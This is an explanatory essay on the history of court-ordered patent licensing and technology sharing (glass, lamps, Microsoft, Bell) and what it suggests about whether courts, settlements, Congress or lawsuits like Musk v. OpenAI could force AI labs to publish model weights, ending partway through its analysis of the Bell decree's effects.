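# What past orders to share technology show about forcing AI labs to release their models

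## What does it mean to force a company to open its technology?

Compelled openness is the use of law to make a company share its technology. In the United States it developed mainly within antitrust law, the law against monopolies and cartels. The companies were usually accused of foreclosure, which means keeping rivals out of a market by controlling something they need, such as customers, supplies or patents. The usual remedy was compulsory licensing, an order that a patent owner let others use its patents, either free or for a reasonable fee. Some orders went further and required companies to share their engineers' unwritten knowledge or the technical specifications of their software. An order to publish an AI model would be an extreme form of compelled openness, and how much the earlier orders can teach about it depends on what each one made the company hand over.

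### Settlements and judgments

A government antitrust suit can end in damages, fines or an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Lawyers also call this order a decree. If the company fights the case to the end and loses, the court writes the order itself, and it is called a contested decree. If the two sides settle, they agree on the terms and the court enters them as a consent decree. Contreras (2015), in *A Brief History of FRAND* (the letters stand for "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory"), points out that both kinds have the same force, so a company that breaks either one is in contempt of court. A consent decree usually doesn't include a finding that the company did anything wrong.

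How much an order can demand can depend on whether the company agreed to it. Hartford-Empire, a maker of machinery for bottle factories, shared a pool of more than 800 patents with other leading firms in the glass trade. By 1938 machines covered by those patents made 94 percent of American glass containers. In 1942 a district court ruled the arrangement anticompetitive and ordered the firms to license all the patents free of charge. The Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 1945 but rejected the free licences as a "confiscation" of property and let the owners charge uniform, reasonable royalties (fees for use). Yet in 1942 the aluminium maker Alcoa and its co-defendants had agreed, in a consent decree, to license their patents on working magnesium free to anyone who would do the same in return. Contreras reads the contrast as a sign that a company may bargain away more than a court could take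 from it. *The Patent System and the Modern Economy* (Frost, 1957), a patent lawyer's study for a Senate subcommittee, described the power to order licences for a reasonable fee as beyond question but the power to order free ones as still unsettled.

### How common the orders were, and why

Before the 1940s, American courts mostly ordered patent owners to stop an abusive practice, or occasionally made them sell the patents. The 1942 consent decrees with Standard Oil of New Jersey, Alcoa and American Bosch appear to be the first that made owners license their patents to anyone who asked, on reasonable terms.

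Many more decrees followed. *Compulsory Patent Licensing under Antitrust Judgments* (Hollabaugh, 1960), a Senate staff report, tabulated 107 from 1941 to 1959. *Competition Policy and Intellectual Property* (Scherer and Watal, 2014) put the number of patents involved at 40,000 to 50,000, or about 7.5 percent of all US patents in force at the time. The 1956 decree against the Bell telephone system alone opened 7,820 patents, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017), which would be about a sixth of the total. Other tallies count different things. The legal scholar Richard Posner found 60 decrees between 1940 and 1969 that set a reasonable royalty, while Contreras finds more than a hundred on fair and reasonable terms between the Second World War and the end of the 1970s.

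Only 13 of the 107 decrees came out of fully litigated cases, so most were settlements in which a company accepted licensing to avoid the cost of a trial and perhaps a harsher penalty. As a whole, the decrees are weaker evidence of what a court could impose on a company that refused to settle.

The authorities turned to this remedy for several reasons. The Depression had left a suspicion that companies were using patents to keep prices high and suppress inventions. Hartford-Empire's president added to it when he told a federal inquiry, the Temporary National Economic Committee, "We know the trade," and said his company could judge better than a competitive market how many bottle makers should have licences. In 1938 President Roosevelt asked Congress to examine the patent laws in connection with monopoly, and a new policy from the Attorney General that year brought consent decrees into general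 use. The war then drew attention to patent agreements between American and German firms, and all three of the 1942 decrees restricted such ties.

Scherer and Watal also note that in a substantial number of the cases patents were not the main target at first, and that licensing looked like the most effective way to make a market more competitive. The trial judge in Hartford-Empire considered dissolving the company, but thought this would go too far without helping the industry, and ordered licences instead. Courts of the period were also receptive to such orders. Barnett, in *The Great Patent Grab*, describes judges and regulators from the late 1930s through the 1970s as largely unsympathetic to patents. This changed in the 1980s with more conservative administrations and judges, so most of the evidence about compulsory licensing comes from a legal climate that no longer exists.

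### Seven forms of openness

Orders to share can take at least seven forms, and they run, roughly, from mild to strong.

The mildest form is a licence for a fee. A patent gives its owner the right to exclude others from using an invention, and in return the owner publishes how the invention works. Any bottle maker could read Hartford-Empire's patents, but it needed permission to build the machine. A licence grants that permission, in effect a promise that the owner will not sue, in exchange for a fee. *Compulsory Licensing* (Gilbert, 2019) recounts that IBM accepted terms like these in 1956 for its patents on tabulating and electronic data-processing machines, on condition that the licensees license their own patents too. Someone then has to decide what fee is reasonable, and Gilbert, an economist who generally favours the remedy, concedes that this often turns a court into a price regulator.

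A free licence gives the same permission and prevents the company from getting around the order by setting a price that no small rival can pay.

Dedicating a patent to the public ends its force altogether, so anyone may use the invention for free. A newcomer unknown to the owner has the same freedom to use it as the largest firm in the industry. A licensee, by contrast, has to apply, accept terms and perhaps offer its own patents in exchange.

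An order to share know-how, unlike the orders described so far, makes a company reveal what it had kept secret. Know-how is the practical knowledge that makes a technology work but that the patent does not contain, such as the right temperature, the order of the steps and the faults to expect. In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld an order that made companies give their patent licensees written information on the methods and processes they used, for three years and at a reasonable charge. The recipient of know-how gets instructions and sometimes training. Without them, Gilbert warns, a licence may do little for competition, though an order to provide them invites long disputes over how much help is enough.

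Software companies have been required to share interfaces, the commands and message formats through which one program interacts with another. Microsoft's 2002 antitrust settlement required it to disclose certain application programming interfaces (APIs), the commands that other companies' programs use to call on features of Windows, and to license the protocols that Windows computers use to communicate with Windows servers. In 2004 the European Commission ordered it to offer rivals complete and accurate specifications for its server protocols. A rival with these documents can write its own product that works with Windows, but it does not receive Windows itself.

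An order to share data gives the recipient a copy of the asset itself, such as a social network's records about its users. The copy becomes outdated, so the order has to say how often the company must update it. The order also has to specify which data is covered, its format, its price and what the recipient may use it for. Gilbert imagines a firm that obtains Facebook's data to start a competing social network, then also profits from using it in a payments app, in a market where nobody had found any harm to competition.

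The strongest form is to make the company publish its source code or model weights. Source code is the text that programmers write, and anyone who has it can read how the program works, run it and change it. Weights also let the recipient run and change the model, but reading them reveals much less about how it works.

### What weights are, and what they leave out

A large language model is a neural network, which is essentially a very long chain of simple arithmetic. The program converts text into numbers, repeatedly multiplies them by other numbers and adds up the results, and ends with a score for every word or piece of a word that might come next. Most of the multipliers are called weights. They start out random. During training, the program predicts the next piece of a real text, compares its prediction with the actual next piece, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that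 would have reduced the error. After an enormous number of these corrections, the weights contain whatever the model has learned about grammar, chemistry or programming, although hardly any single weight means anything by itself. Later training on graded answers and solved tasks adjusts the same weights.

*Untangling AI Openness*, a law review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, describes how the weights fit into an AI system. Training code, running on specialised chips, processes training data to produce the weights. The weights, the architecture (the plan of the network) and a system prompt (a standing set of written instructions) together form the complete model. Further code and chips then run the model for users, while the company's filters screen requests and its logs record use.

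An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The release has to reveal the architecture, since the weights are useless without it, and it normally comes with code for running the model. The training data and training code may also be public, but they often stay private. A download cannot include compute, the processing power needed to train or run a model. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, so anyone who downloads a very large model has to buy or rent powerful hardware to run it. Nobel and colleagues make the general point that a closed layer of hardware limits the openness of everything that runs on it. A lab's safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with serious harm. The release leaves out the filters and monitoring, which run on the lab's own servers.

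Weights alone do not show how to train the next model. Nobody can tell from them which texts the lab used or discarded, how it set up the training run, or what it had tried before without success. The recipient can train the model further on its own data, which is called fine-tuning, and can use the model's answers to train another model. But a lab that wants to build a much more capable model than the published one still needs data, training code, a great deal of compute and people who know how to put them together.

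The familiar comparison with open-source software is misleading because a model's weights are closer to the finished program that a customer installs than to the source code behind it. Nobel and colleagues complain that policymakers took from software the idea that a product is either open or closed, and that access to source code determines which it is.

### Permission and possession

A patent licence and a model's weights leave out different things. A bottle maker with a licence from Hartford-Empire could study how the machine worked and was free to build one, but it had to do the building itself and perhaps learn a good deal that the patent left out. The recipient of a model's weights can use the model as soon as it has the chips to run it, though it may never learn how the lab made the model.

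Unlike patent licences, published model weights also can't be taken back. A court can rewrite a licence, as the Supreme Court did when it turned free licences into paid ones, and a licence to a US patent applies only in the United States. People can download published weights anywhere, and an appeal court can't recall those copies, nor can the lab correct them later. Careless and malicious users will have them as well as honest competitors.

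What does the history of these orders suggest about whether a court or regulator could make an AI lab publish a frontier model, and what would happen if it did? A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of ability at the time. Rivals might use the weights to compete, or they might still lack the compute, know-how and customers to do so. There might be more follow-on innovation, meaning new inventions that build on an earlier one, which economists usually measure by later patents that cite the first. But labs that expected the same treatment might do less research. Any gain would also have to be weighed against the marginal risk of the release, which is the extra danger it creates beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible. One of the milder forms of openness might do as much for competition, or none of them might do very much.

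## Could a court or regulator order an AI lab to publish its models?

No court or regulator is publicly known to have ordered an AI lab to publish a model's weights. Such an order could come about in four ways. A court could impose it on a lab that had broken antitrust law. A lab could accept it in a consent decree to end a lawsuit. Congress could require publication by statute, or give an agency the power to require it. Or a court could hold a lab to a promise to share its technology, as Elon Musk originally requested when he sued OpenAI.

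Most of the case law concerns antitrust, where a plaintiff has to prove a violation before a court considers a remedy. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade (section 1) and monopolising a market (section 2). A lab that wins its customers with a better model has done neither, even if it has most of the market. The plaintiff would have to show unlawful conduct, such as using exclusive contracts to keep rivals from getting the chips they needed. Even then, judges have been wary of remedies that give a company's technology away.

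### Free licences at the Supreme Court

In Hartford-Empire, a 1945 antitrust case in the glass industry, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected free patent licences and struck out an order to supply drawings of the machinery at cost plus a profit. It reasoned that a civil antitrust suit exists to stop a violation and prevent another, so a judge can't use the decree to punish. It also said that patents are property, and that a company with valid patents does not have to surrender them because it once abused them. The Court noted that Congress had been rejecting proposals for compulsory licensing since 1877 and, since 1908, bills to cancel patents that their owners had used to break the antitrust laws.

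The ruling is weaker than its language suggests. Only six justices took part, and they split four to two. The government had not challenged the patents' validity or complained that Hartford's royalties were too high, and Hartford had already dropped its restrictions on what licensees could make. The Court did order Corning to dedicate one patent to the public, but only because Corning had said it was willing to give it up.

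Two years later the government tried again, against National Lead and du Pont, which together made about 90 percent of the country's titanium pigments, used in paint, paper and rubber. It asked the U.S. Supreme Court either to bar the companies from ever enforcing their titanium patents or to make them license the patents for free. National Lead supported free licences, while du Pont opposed them. The Court left the reasonable royalty in place. Two smaller producers had grown while paying royalties, so free licences did not seem necessary, and it seemed unfair to cut every royalty to zero, whatever the patents were worth, "without special proof". But the Court expressly declined to decide whether a judge could ever order free licences, and it accepted that a fair royalty on some patents might be zero.

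The National Lead decision also limited how much secret knowledge a court should demand. The Court upheld an order to share know-how, but only with licensees and only about the methods in use under the licensed patents. The government had wanted any applicant to be able to buy technical information about making the pigments. The Court refused because making the information that widely available would "discourage, rather than encourage, competitive research". Published weights would be available to everybody, so publication is closer to the disclosure the Court rejected than to the one it allowed. A lab's opponents could answer that weights reveal much less about how to build the next model than the government's proposal would have revealed about making pigment.

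### The General Electric lamp judgment

A trial judge, Phillip Forman, took up the question the Supreme Court had left open. General Electric had dominated the market for incandescent light bulbs for decades, partly through its patent licences. *The Development and Structure of the U.S. Electric Lamp Industry* (Rogers, 1980), a staff study for the Federal Trade Commission, describes how the smaller licensees pooled their patents with General Electric's and accepted production quotas, usually set as a percentage of General Electric's own sales. The quotas prevented licensees from growing at General Electric's expense. Forman found in 1949 that General Electric and its partners had broken both sections of the Sherman Act.

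The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey imposed his remedy in *United States v. General Electric Co* (1953). The defendants had to dedicate all their existing patents on lamps and lamp parts to the public. Time reported that no court had ordered such a gift before in a contested antitrust suit. The magazine described the gift as "trade secrets", which is misleading because anyone could already read the patents.

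Forman thought National Lead had cast "a shadow" on the idea that Hartford-Empire ruled out all free licences. He then gave practical reasons for going further than either case. Profit margins on lamps were so thin that even a modest royalty might keep a small firm out of the market. The defendants also held an "arsenal" of patents, and a small firm that couldn't afford to challenge each one in court would end up paying for patents that might be invalid. General Electric had built its position largely by stretching its patents on lamps and their parts, so Forman saw making those patents free as a way to undo that advantage, not as a punishment.

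Forman also answered the charge of confiscation. He argued that an owner under an ordinary compulsory licence has already lost its monopoly and sometimes has to accept a royalty set by someone else, and that free licensing and dedication extended the same principle. But he added that judges should not order them indiscriminately.

General Electric argued that free licences would do everything the government needed, whereas dedicating the patents to the public would also benefit companies outside the lamp industry. Forman rejected this objection because the defendants' abuse of the patents would have justified invalidating them, so any benefit to other industries was a normal consequence of ending a patent monopoly. An AI lab would probably raise the same objection, because a published model is available to far more people than the competitors an antitrust court wants to help.

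In the New Jersey judgment, Forman still let the defendants charge royalties on their patents for lamp-making machinery, because he expected independent machine builders to manage with a licence and General Electric's blueprints. He required only General Electric to license its future patents, and for five years rather than the ten the government had asked for. The company could charge a reasonable royalty and ask for licences in return. Forman also refused to make it sell half its lamp factories.

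The judgment is the best legal authority for making a company give something away after a trial. But it's a single trial court's decision, which other courts don't have to follow, and it only let people use, for free, inventions that the patents had already described. Forman did not make General Electric publish a secret product for anyone to copy.

### What happened to the lamp market

The same companies continued to dominate the market. According to Rogers, the market share of the four largest lamp makers fell from 93 percent in 1954 to 87 percent in 1972, and that of the eight largest fell from 97 to 93 percent. But two foreign manufacturers, Philips and Tungsram, entered the American market, which the old international lamp cartel would have prevented.

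Rogers thought the patents had lost much of their force by 1953. The most important ones had expired or failed in court, and companies without a General Electric licence had raised their share of the market from under 3 percent in 1928 to 14.3 percent in 1941. The smaller licensees gave up their agreements in 1944, nine years before the judgment.

Other advantages remained. General Electric had to supply blueprints, but Rogers doubted that a newcomer could run the machines cheaply enough to compete. Anyone could ask for the plans of the ribbon machine, which made the glass bulbs, but no new firm had entered that part of the business by 1980. Size was also a problem because a single efficient high-volume plant produced between 7 percent and more than 60 percent of national output, depending on the type of lamp. Households also preferred bulbs with the General Electric name.

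The biggest change in the industry came instead from Sylvania, a General Electric licensee with about 5.5 percent of the market for ordinary bulbs. General Electric had developed the fluorescent lamp in the 1930s but was in no hurry to sell it. Sylvania noticed that its licence did not cover fluorescent lamps, started making them, and took 20 percent of the fluorescent market.

This does not prove that the order was useless. Rogers allowed that the companies may have competed harder after it, but had no good evidence either way, and in 1967 the industry's margins were still far above the manufacturing average. We also cannot know how a similar order would have worked in 1925, when the patents were strong. A lab could still cite the episode in its defence, because courts are supposed to choose effective remedies, and free patents did not displace the leading firms in this industry.

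### The request to open Internet Explorer

The closest precedent for an order to publish a model is an order that a court refused to issue against Microsoft. In 1998 the United States and a group of states sued the company over its monopoly in operating systems for personal computers. Developers wrote their programs for Windows because most people used it, and people used Windows because it had the programs. This circle, known as the applications barrier to entry, kept rival operating systems out of the market.

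Netscape's browser, Navigator, threatened the dominance of Windows. A browser can serve as middleware, software that other programs run on, so a program written for Navigator would work on any computer that had Navigator, with or without Windows. Microsoft responded, among other things, by binding its own browser, Internet Explorer, so tightly into Windows that computer makers had little reason to install a second one. The courts held this was unlawful. The trial judge ordered Microsoft to split in two, but an appeals court threw out the breakup in 2001 and asked for a remedy "tailored to fit the wrong".

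The federal government and nine states then settled. Nine other states and the District of Columbia sought stronger remedies, including an order that Microsoft release Internet Explorer as open source. Microsoft would have had to disclose all the source code of its browser software and give everyone a free, permanent right to use the code, change it and distribute the result. After 32 days of hearings, the new trial judge refused to order this. Only Massachusetts appealed, and it lost in the D.C. Circuit's *Commonwealth of Massachusetts, ex rel. v. Microsoft Corporation* (2004).

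The court's first objection was that the remedy did not match the violation. Microsoft had acted against middleware, so the decree needed to reopen the market to middleware makers, which it did by freeing computer makers to install rival browsers. Opening Internet Explorer would mostly have helped Apple and Linux, whose competing operating systems Microsoft had not directly targeted. The court admitted in a footnote that it made no difference economically which kind of rival threatened Windows, but it thought the trial judge could reasonably focus on the kind Microsoft had attacked. A court can therefore reject a remedy that would help competition because it has too little to do with what the company did wrong.

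Massachusetts had evidence for the remedy. The states' economist, Carl Shapiro, testified that an open-source Internet Explorer would lower the applications barrier, and a RealNetworks witness said users could play more kinds of audio and video if Microsoft revealed how the browser's built-in media player worked. The D.C. Circuit replied that there was more than one way to lower the barrier, and that the RealNetworks testimony showed a benefit to particular competitors, not to competition. It also agreed with the trial judge that a disclosure order should not be broad enough to let rivals clone Microsoft's products.

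The court was just as worried about how much value Microsoft would lose. Bill Gates put the company's investment in Internet Explorer at more than $750 million. Microsoft could have gone on using its code, but so could everyone else, and the court said this would "confiscate much of the value" of the investment. It therefore treated the proposal like an order to sell off part of the company, which requires stronger proof that the unlawful conduct created or preserved the company's dominance. The states had not supplied that proof. When Massachusetts cited National Lead, the court called the case "worse than no support" because the licences in it were not free. That reading was rather harsh, since the National Lead decision had left the question of free licences open.

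The D.C. Circuit held that the trial judge was entitled to refuse the open-source order, but it did not rule out such orders in every case. An appeals court reviews a remedy only for abuse of discretion, which means it decides whether the trial judge's choice was reasonable, not whether it was the best one.

An AI lab could still use every one of those reasons. If a lab had used exclusive contracts to keep its rivals short of computing power, the obvious remedy would be to cancel the contracts. Publishing the weights would help companies that the contracts had never affected, let all of them offer the lab's model immediately, and wipe out much of the value of an asset that may have cost far more than Internet Explorer. The lab would also say that it owed its lead to research and spending, and the plaintiff would have to show otherwise.

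The argument for publication is stronger if a lab used the model to commit the violation or obtained it through the violation. Suppose several labs pooled their models and agreed on who could use them and for what, as the glass makers did with their patents, or a lab acquired its best model by unlawfully buying a competitor. A plaintiff could then argue, as Forman did about lamp patents, that publication would take away an advantage the company should never have had. A judge might still prefer to cancel the agreement or undo the purchase.

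Delay would be a problem even for a plaintiff with a strong case. The lamp suit against General Electric began in January 1941 and produced its remedy in October 1953, and the Microsoft litigation ran from 1998 to 2004. The model at issue would be obsolete by the end of a case that long. To matter, an order would have to cover models the lab had not yet built, and even Judge Forman, in the lamp suit, let General Electric charge a fee for later inventions.

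### Settling instead of fighting

A consent decree avoids most of these difficulties, because the company agrees to the remedy and no one has to prove that it fits. In the lamp case, Westinghouse settled in 1942 and agreed to license its lamp patents free of charge, 11 years before the New Jersey court imposed anything on General Electric. A lab facing a breakup might likewise prefer to release a model, particularly an ageing one.

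A judge would still have to approve the deal. Under the Tunney Act, the government must publish a proposed antitrust settlement and respond to comments, and the court must find that the settlement is in the public interest. Microsoft's settlement drew more than 32,000 comments. Two trade associations that thought it too weak won the right to appeal, but the D.C. Circuit rejected all their objections. People who thought a model too dangerous to release could object through the same procedure. The outcome in the Microsoft case suggests that they would have trouble overturning a settlement that the government and the lab both wanted.

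### Musk v. OpenAI

A promise to be open might bind a lab that has broken no antitrust law. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit, and its founding certificate said it would seek to open-source its technology for the public benefit "when applicable". Musk, a co-founder, contributed $38 million in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI later added a for-profit arm and stopped releasing its leading models.

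Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024. He alleged that the founders had agreed to keep the technology open, with an exception for safety, and asked the court to order OpenAI to make its research and technology available to the public. No one had come closer to asking a court to order the release of a frontier model. But Musk withdrew the suit that June and filed a new one in federal court in August.

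Musk's demands had changed by the trial in spring 2026. He claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its original mission to develop AI for the good of humanity, according to Bennett and Holmes in *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that he wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, the removal of chief executive Sam Altman from the board, and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. None of these measures would by itself have made OpenAI release a model.

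After two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. It did not decide what OpenAI had promised. The verdict form dealt only with timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). The jury's role was advisory, so the decision belonged to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who accepted the finding and dismissed the case on 18 May. The American Bazaar reports that the cut-off dates ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim, and quotes the judge as saying that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

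No court has decided whether OpenAI's early statements amounted to an enforceable promise. OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that Musk's donations had no conditions, and any lab could point to words like "when applicable" to argue that it made no binding promise. It is also unclear whether a judge who found a broken promise would order the release of a model instead of awarding money. An appeal about time limits can't settle either question, but if Musk wins it, a later trial could. This route could work only against labs that promised to be open.

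### Models trained on material taken unlawfully

Some critics of the labs want publication to be the penalty for training a model on material that the lab had no right to use. This would give the public something back from a system built out of other people's work, but it is an awkward legal remedy. It would do little for the writers and artists whose work the lab took, and might leave them worse off, because a model can reproduce parts of what it has memorised and nobody could recall the published copies. An antitrust court would also be constrained by the rule in Hartford-Empire against using a decree to punish.

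American regulators have ordered deletion rather than publication. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission reached a settlement with the photo app company Everalbum that required it to delete facial recognition models trained on customers' pictures. Deleting a model stops the company from benefiting from its wrongdoing, without passing that benefit to others.

### Could Congress require it?

The Supreme Court's reasoning in Hartford-Empire is much less of an obstacle to a statute. The justices objected to judges creating duties that Congress had declined to create, so Congress could create them. A statute could apply without a prior violation and cover every lab above a certain size. An agency could then write the detailed rules, but only within the powers the statute gave it.

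The main constitutional limit would be the Fifth Amendment clause "nor shall private property be taken for public use without just compensation". Judges and scholars have argued about those words for two centuries, and Feldman (2023) notes that they still don't agree, but it is reasonably clear that the clause can protect trade secrets. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court considered a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency disclose data that pesticide makers had submitted to get their products approved. The Court held that a trade secret is property. A secret's value comes mostly from the right to exclude others from it, which disclosure permanently destroys.

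Unpublished weights look like trade secrets, because they are valuable as long as competitors don't have them and labs take steps to guard them. An order to publish them would end the secrecy, whereas a patent owner forced to license its patent still keeps the patent and usually collects a fee.

But Monsanto lost much of its claim. The Court held that the company could complain of a taking only for data it had submitted while the law guaranteed confidentiality. It could not do so for data it had submitted later, when the law openly allowed the agency to disclose it, because it had known the terms and had wanted the approval anyway. Congress might therefore do better to announce a rule for future models than to demand the weights of existing ones. For instance, it could make publication a condition of a benefit that a lab was free to turn down, such as a research grant or a government contract.

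It is less certain that Congress could make publication a condition of selling a model at all. In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), the government argued that growers who chose to sell raisins had accepted a duty to give up part of their crop. The Supreme Court disagreed, and said that selling a lawful product was not a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for part of the crop. A lab would make the same argument about selling access to a chatbot. The government would reply that a frontier model, like a pesticide, is a dangerous product that the state has good reason to license.

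Even a lab that won this argument might not be able to keep its weights secret. The clause requires the government to pay for what it takes but does not forbid the taking, and in Monsanto the Court would not block the disclosure as long as the company could sue for compensation afterwards. Congress would then have to decide whether to pay what a leading model was worth, which could be many billions of dollars. Compensation is also a weaker objection to an antitrust decree than to a statute, if one accepts Forman's view that opening an abused asset only removes an unlawful advantage. The D.C. Circuit was plainly less sympathetic to that view.

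### When another law forbids publication

A court or regulator's order to publish a model might also conflict with export controls enforced by another part of the government. The United States restricts the export of sensitive technology, and anyone in the world can download published weights. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) recounts that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Customers could reach those models only through servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. Officials willing to restrict that kind of access would likely also be concerned about published weights, which no one can withdraw once they have been downloaded.

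An order to publish a model would not necessarily conflict with export rules. American export rules have generally exempted software and information that are already public, and officials might apply that exemption to weights released under a court order, though this is untested. The federal government would also be unlikely to seek a release that one of its own departments was about to prohibit. But a state or private plaintiff might well seek one, just as Massachusetts continued to seek the Internet Explorer code after the Justice Department had settled. A judge could avoid a conflict by making publication conditional on the Commerce Department's approval, which would give the department a veto over the remedy.

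## What happened when Bell had to license its patents for free?

The best evidence on how an order to share technology affects innovation comes from the 1956 consent decree against the Bell System, the companies that ran most of the American telephone network. The decree made Bell license its existing patents for free. Other inventors then built on those patents more than they otherwise would have, but mostly in industries the lawsuit did not concern.

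### The suit and the settlement

The Bell System's parent company, American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), controlled 98 percent of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85 percent of the local ones. Its local and regional telephone companies bought all their equipment from another AT&T subsidiary, Western Electric, which gave Western Electric more than 90 percent of the market for telephone equipment. A rival that designed a better telephone had hardly anyone to sell it to, because AT&T owned nearly all the buyers.

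In January 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T and Western Electric for monopolising telephone equipment through exclusive contracts and refusals to license patents. As Watzinger and colleagues recount, the government wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T, split it into three competing companies, and make AT&T buy its equipment through competitive bidding. It also wanted Bell to license its patents for a reasonable fee, rather than for free.

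The Defense Department opposed the breakup. Bell Laboratories, Bell's research arm, had helped develop the Allies' radar in the Second World War, and Bell ran Sandia National Laboratories, which developed nuclear weapons. In 1952 Bell asked the department to help get the case suspended during the Korean War. After President Eisenhower took office in 1953, the company pressed the government to drop the suit altogether. The Attorney General, Herbert Brownell, invited Bell to propose concessions "with no real injury" to itself. Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, wrote to Brownell that separating Western Electric from Bell would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation".

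The new head of the Antitrust Division, Stanley Barnes, had inherited 144 open cases and wanted to clear them quickly. *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit*, from History of Computer Communications (the title names the wrong company), describes private meetings in 1953 at which Justice Department officials hinted that they would drop the breakup in exchange for a face-saving concession. In June 1954 AT&T offered to license all its patents for reasonable fees. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated telephone companies, also told the Justice Department that it saw no need to separate Western Electric, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*.

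Investors seem to have liked the prospect of a settlement. AT&T's shares gained about 11 percent relative to the other companies in the Dow Jones index in early 1954, as the outline of a deal emerged. They barely moved when Judge Thomas Meaney signed the decree on 24 January 1956. No witness had testified by then, as Judge Biunno later pointed out in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (1981), and Bell admitted nothing.

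### What the decree required

Under the decree, anyone who applied could get a free licence to any Bell patent issued before the decree, and could use it to make any equipment they liked. This covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all US patents in force. Bell had previously charged royalties of 1 to 6 percent of the sales price, with lower rates for companies that offered their own patents in exchange.

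The only condition Bell could put on a free licence was that the applicant license its own patents to Bell in return, if they were useful for telephone service, for a reasonable fee. Applicants had to pay a reasonable fee for any Bell patent issued after the decree. If the two sides couldn't agree on a fee within 90 days, either could go to court, where Bell had to prove that the amount it wanted was reasonable.

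Three companies that had been exchanging patents with Bell under agreements from 1932 did not automatically get free use of its older patents. Under the decree, General Electric, Westinghouse and the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) had to pay a reasonable fee unless they let Bell use their own older patents for free.

Licensees could also buy the manufacturing drawings and specifications for equipment that Western Electric made for the Bell companies. Only applicants that were based in the United States and not under foreign control could buy them, so a foreign firm could get the patents but not the drawings.

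The other main part of the decree confined Bell to telecommunications. AT&T could provide only regulated communications services, and Western Electric could make only the kinds of equipment that the Bell companies used, with an exception for government work. Bell therefore couldn't enter the computer business. But AT&T kept Western Electric, and the Bell operating companies could keep buying from it without seeking other bids.

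Of the freed patents, 58 percent had their main use outside telecommunications. Some came from war work, and others came from basic research, which Bell Labs pursued because nobody could predict which branch of science would improve the telephone. Economists can therefore compare the order's effects in an industry that Bell dominated with its effects in many industries where Bell sold nothing.

### How economists measured the effect

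Watzinger and colleagues measured follow-on innovation in the usual way, by counting later patents that cited Bell's. They excluded Bell's citations of its own patents. The measure still worked after the decree because a new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, even if those are free to use.

The economists had to estimate how many citations Bell's patents would have received without the decree. Comparing citations before and after 1956 would be misleading, because patents attract fewer citations as they age. For each Bell patent, they looked for control patents from other companies with the same publication year, technology class and number of citations before the lawsuit. They found matches for 4,533 Bell patents, which they compared with 70,180 controls. They used only Bell patents published before 1949, so that Bell could not have changed what it patented in response to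 the suit.

They then used a method called difference-in-differences, which measures how much each group changed over the same period and subtracts the control group's change from the other group's. The control group's change stands in for everything that would have happened anyway, such as the ageing of the patents, so the remainder is the estimated effect of the decree. The figures below are calculated from the estimates in the 2017 working paper and show the average number of citations that a patent received from other companies in a year.

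| | 1949–1954 | 1955–1960 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell patents | 0.179 | 0.135 | −0.044 |
| Control patents | 0.183 | 0.119 | −0.064 |
| Difference between the changes | | | 0.020 |

Citations fell for both Bell's patents and the controls, but less for Bell's. If Bell's patents had followed the controls, they would have dropped from 0.179 to 0.115 citations a year. They received 0.135, which is 0.020, or about 17 percent, more. The standard error of that estimate is 0.006, so the true increase could plausibly be between about 7 and 28 percent.

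The increase was small in absolute terms, at 0.020 extra citations per patent a year. Over six years and 7,820 patents, that comes to about 940 citations, assuming that the patents outside the sample gained as much as those in it. Total citations rose even though Bell cited its own work slightly less.

The method assumes that citations to the two groups would have continued to move together without the decree. Nobody can observe that directly, but they did track each other closely from 1949 to 1954. In the working paper they separate in 1955, a year before the decree. The economists attribute this to the settlement talks. Bell had proposed licensing in 1954, and the New York Times reported on the negotiations in May 1955. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), a summary of the version published in 2020, puts the separation in 1956. In both versions the gap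 closes around 1960, roughly when the average Bell patent in the sample expired and the free licence stopped making a difference.

### Was it really the decree?

Bell's patents might have become more useful in the mid-1950s even without free licensing, because electronics was growing fast and Bell had a lot of patents in it. Matching Bell's patents with others in the same technology class deals with part of this problem, but Bell's inventions could still have been unusually well suited to the technology that came next.

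The decree changed little for the four companies with special terms. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse already had access to Bell's patents, and so did International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT), which shared a patent pool with Bell. If Bell's technology had suddenly become more valuable, these companies would have noticed as quickly as anyone. Watzinger and colleagues found that the four companies did not cite Bell patents more often after the decree. The economists argue that they would have detected a real change, because these companies made 12 percent of all citations to Bell.

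This check is somewhat weaker than it looks, because all four were big, established companies, and the big, established companies that did gain free access hardly increased their citations either. The decree may have had no effect on the four because it didn't apply to them, or because large companies didn't respond much to anything that happened to Bell's patents in those years. But the increase was also smaller among firms that already had a Bell licence, as one would expect if access caused the increase.

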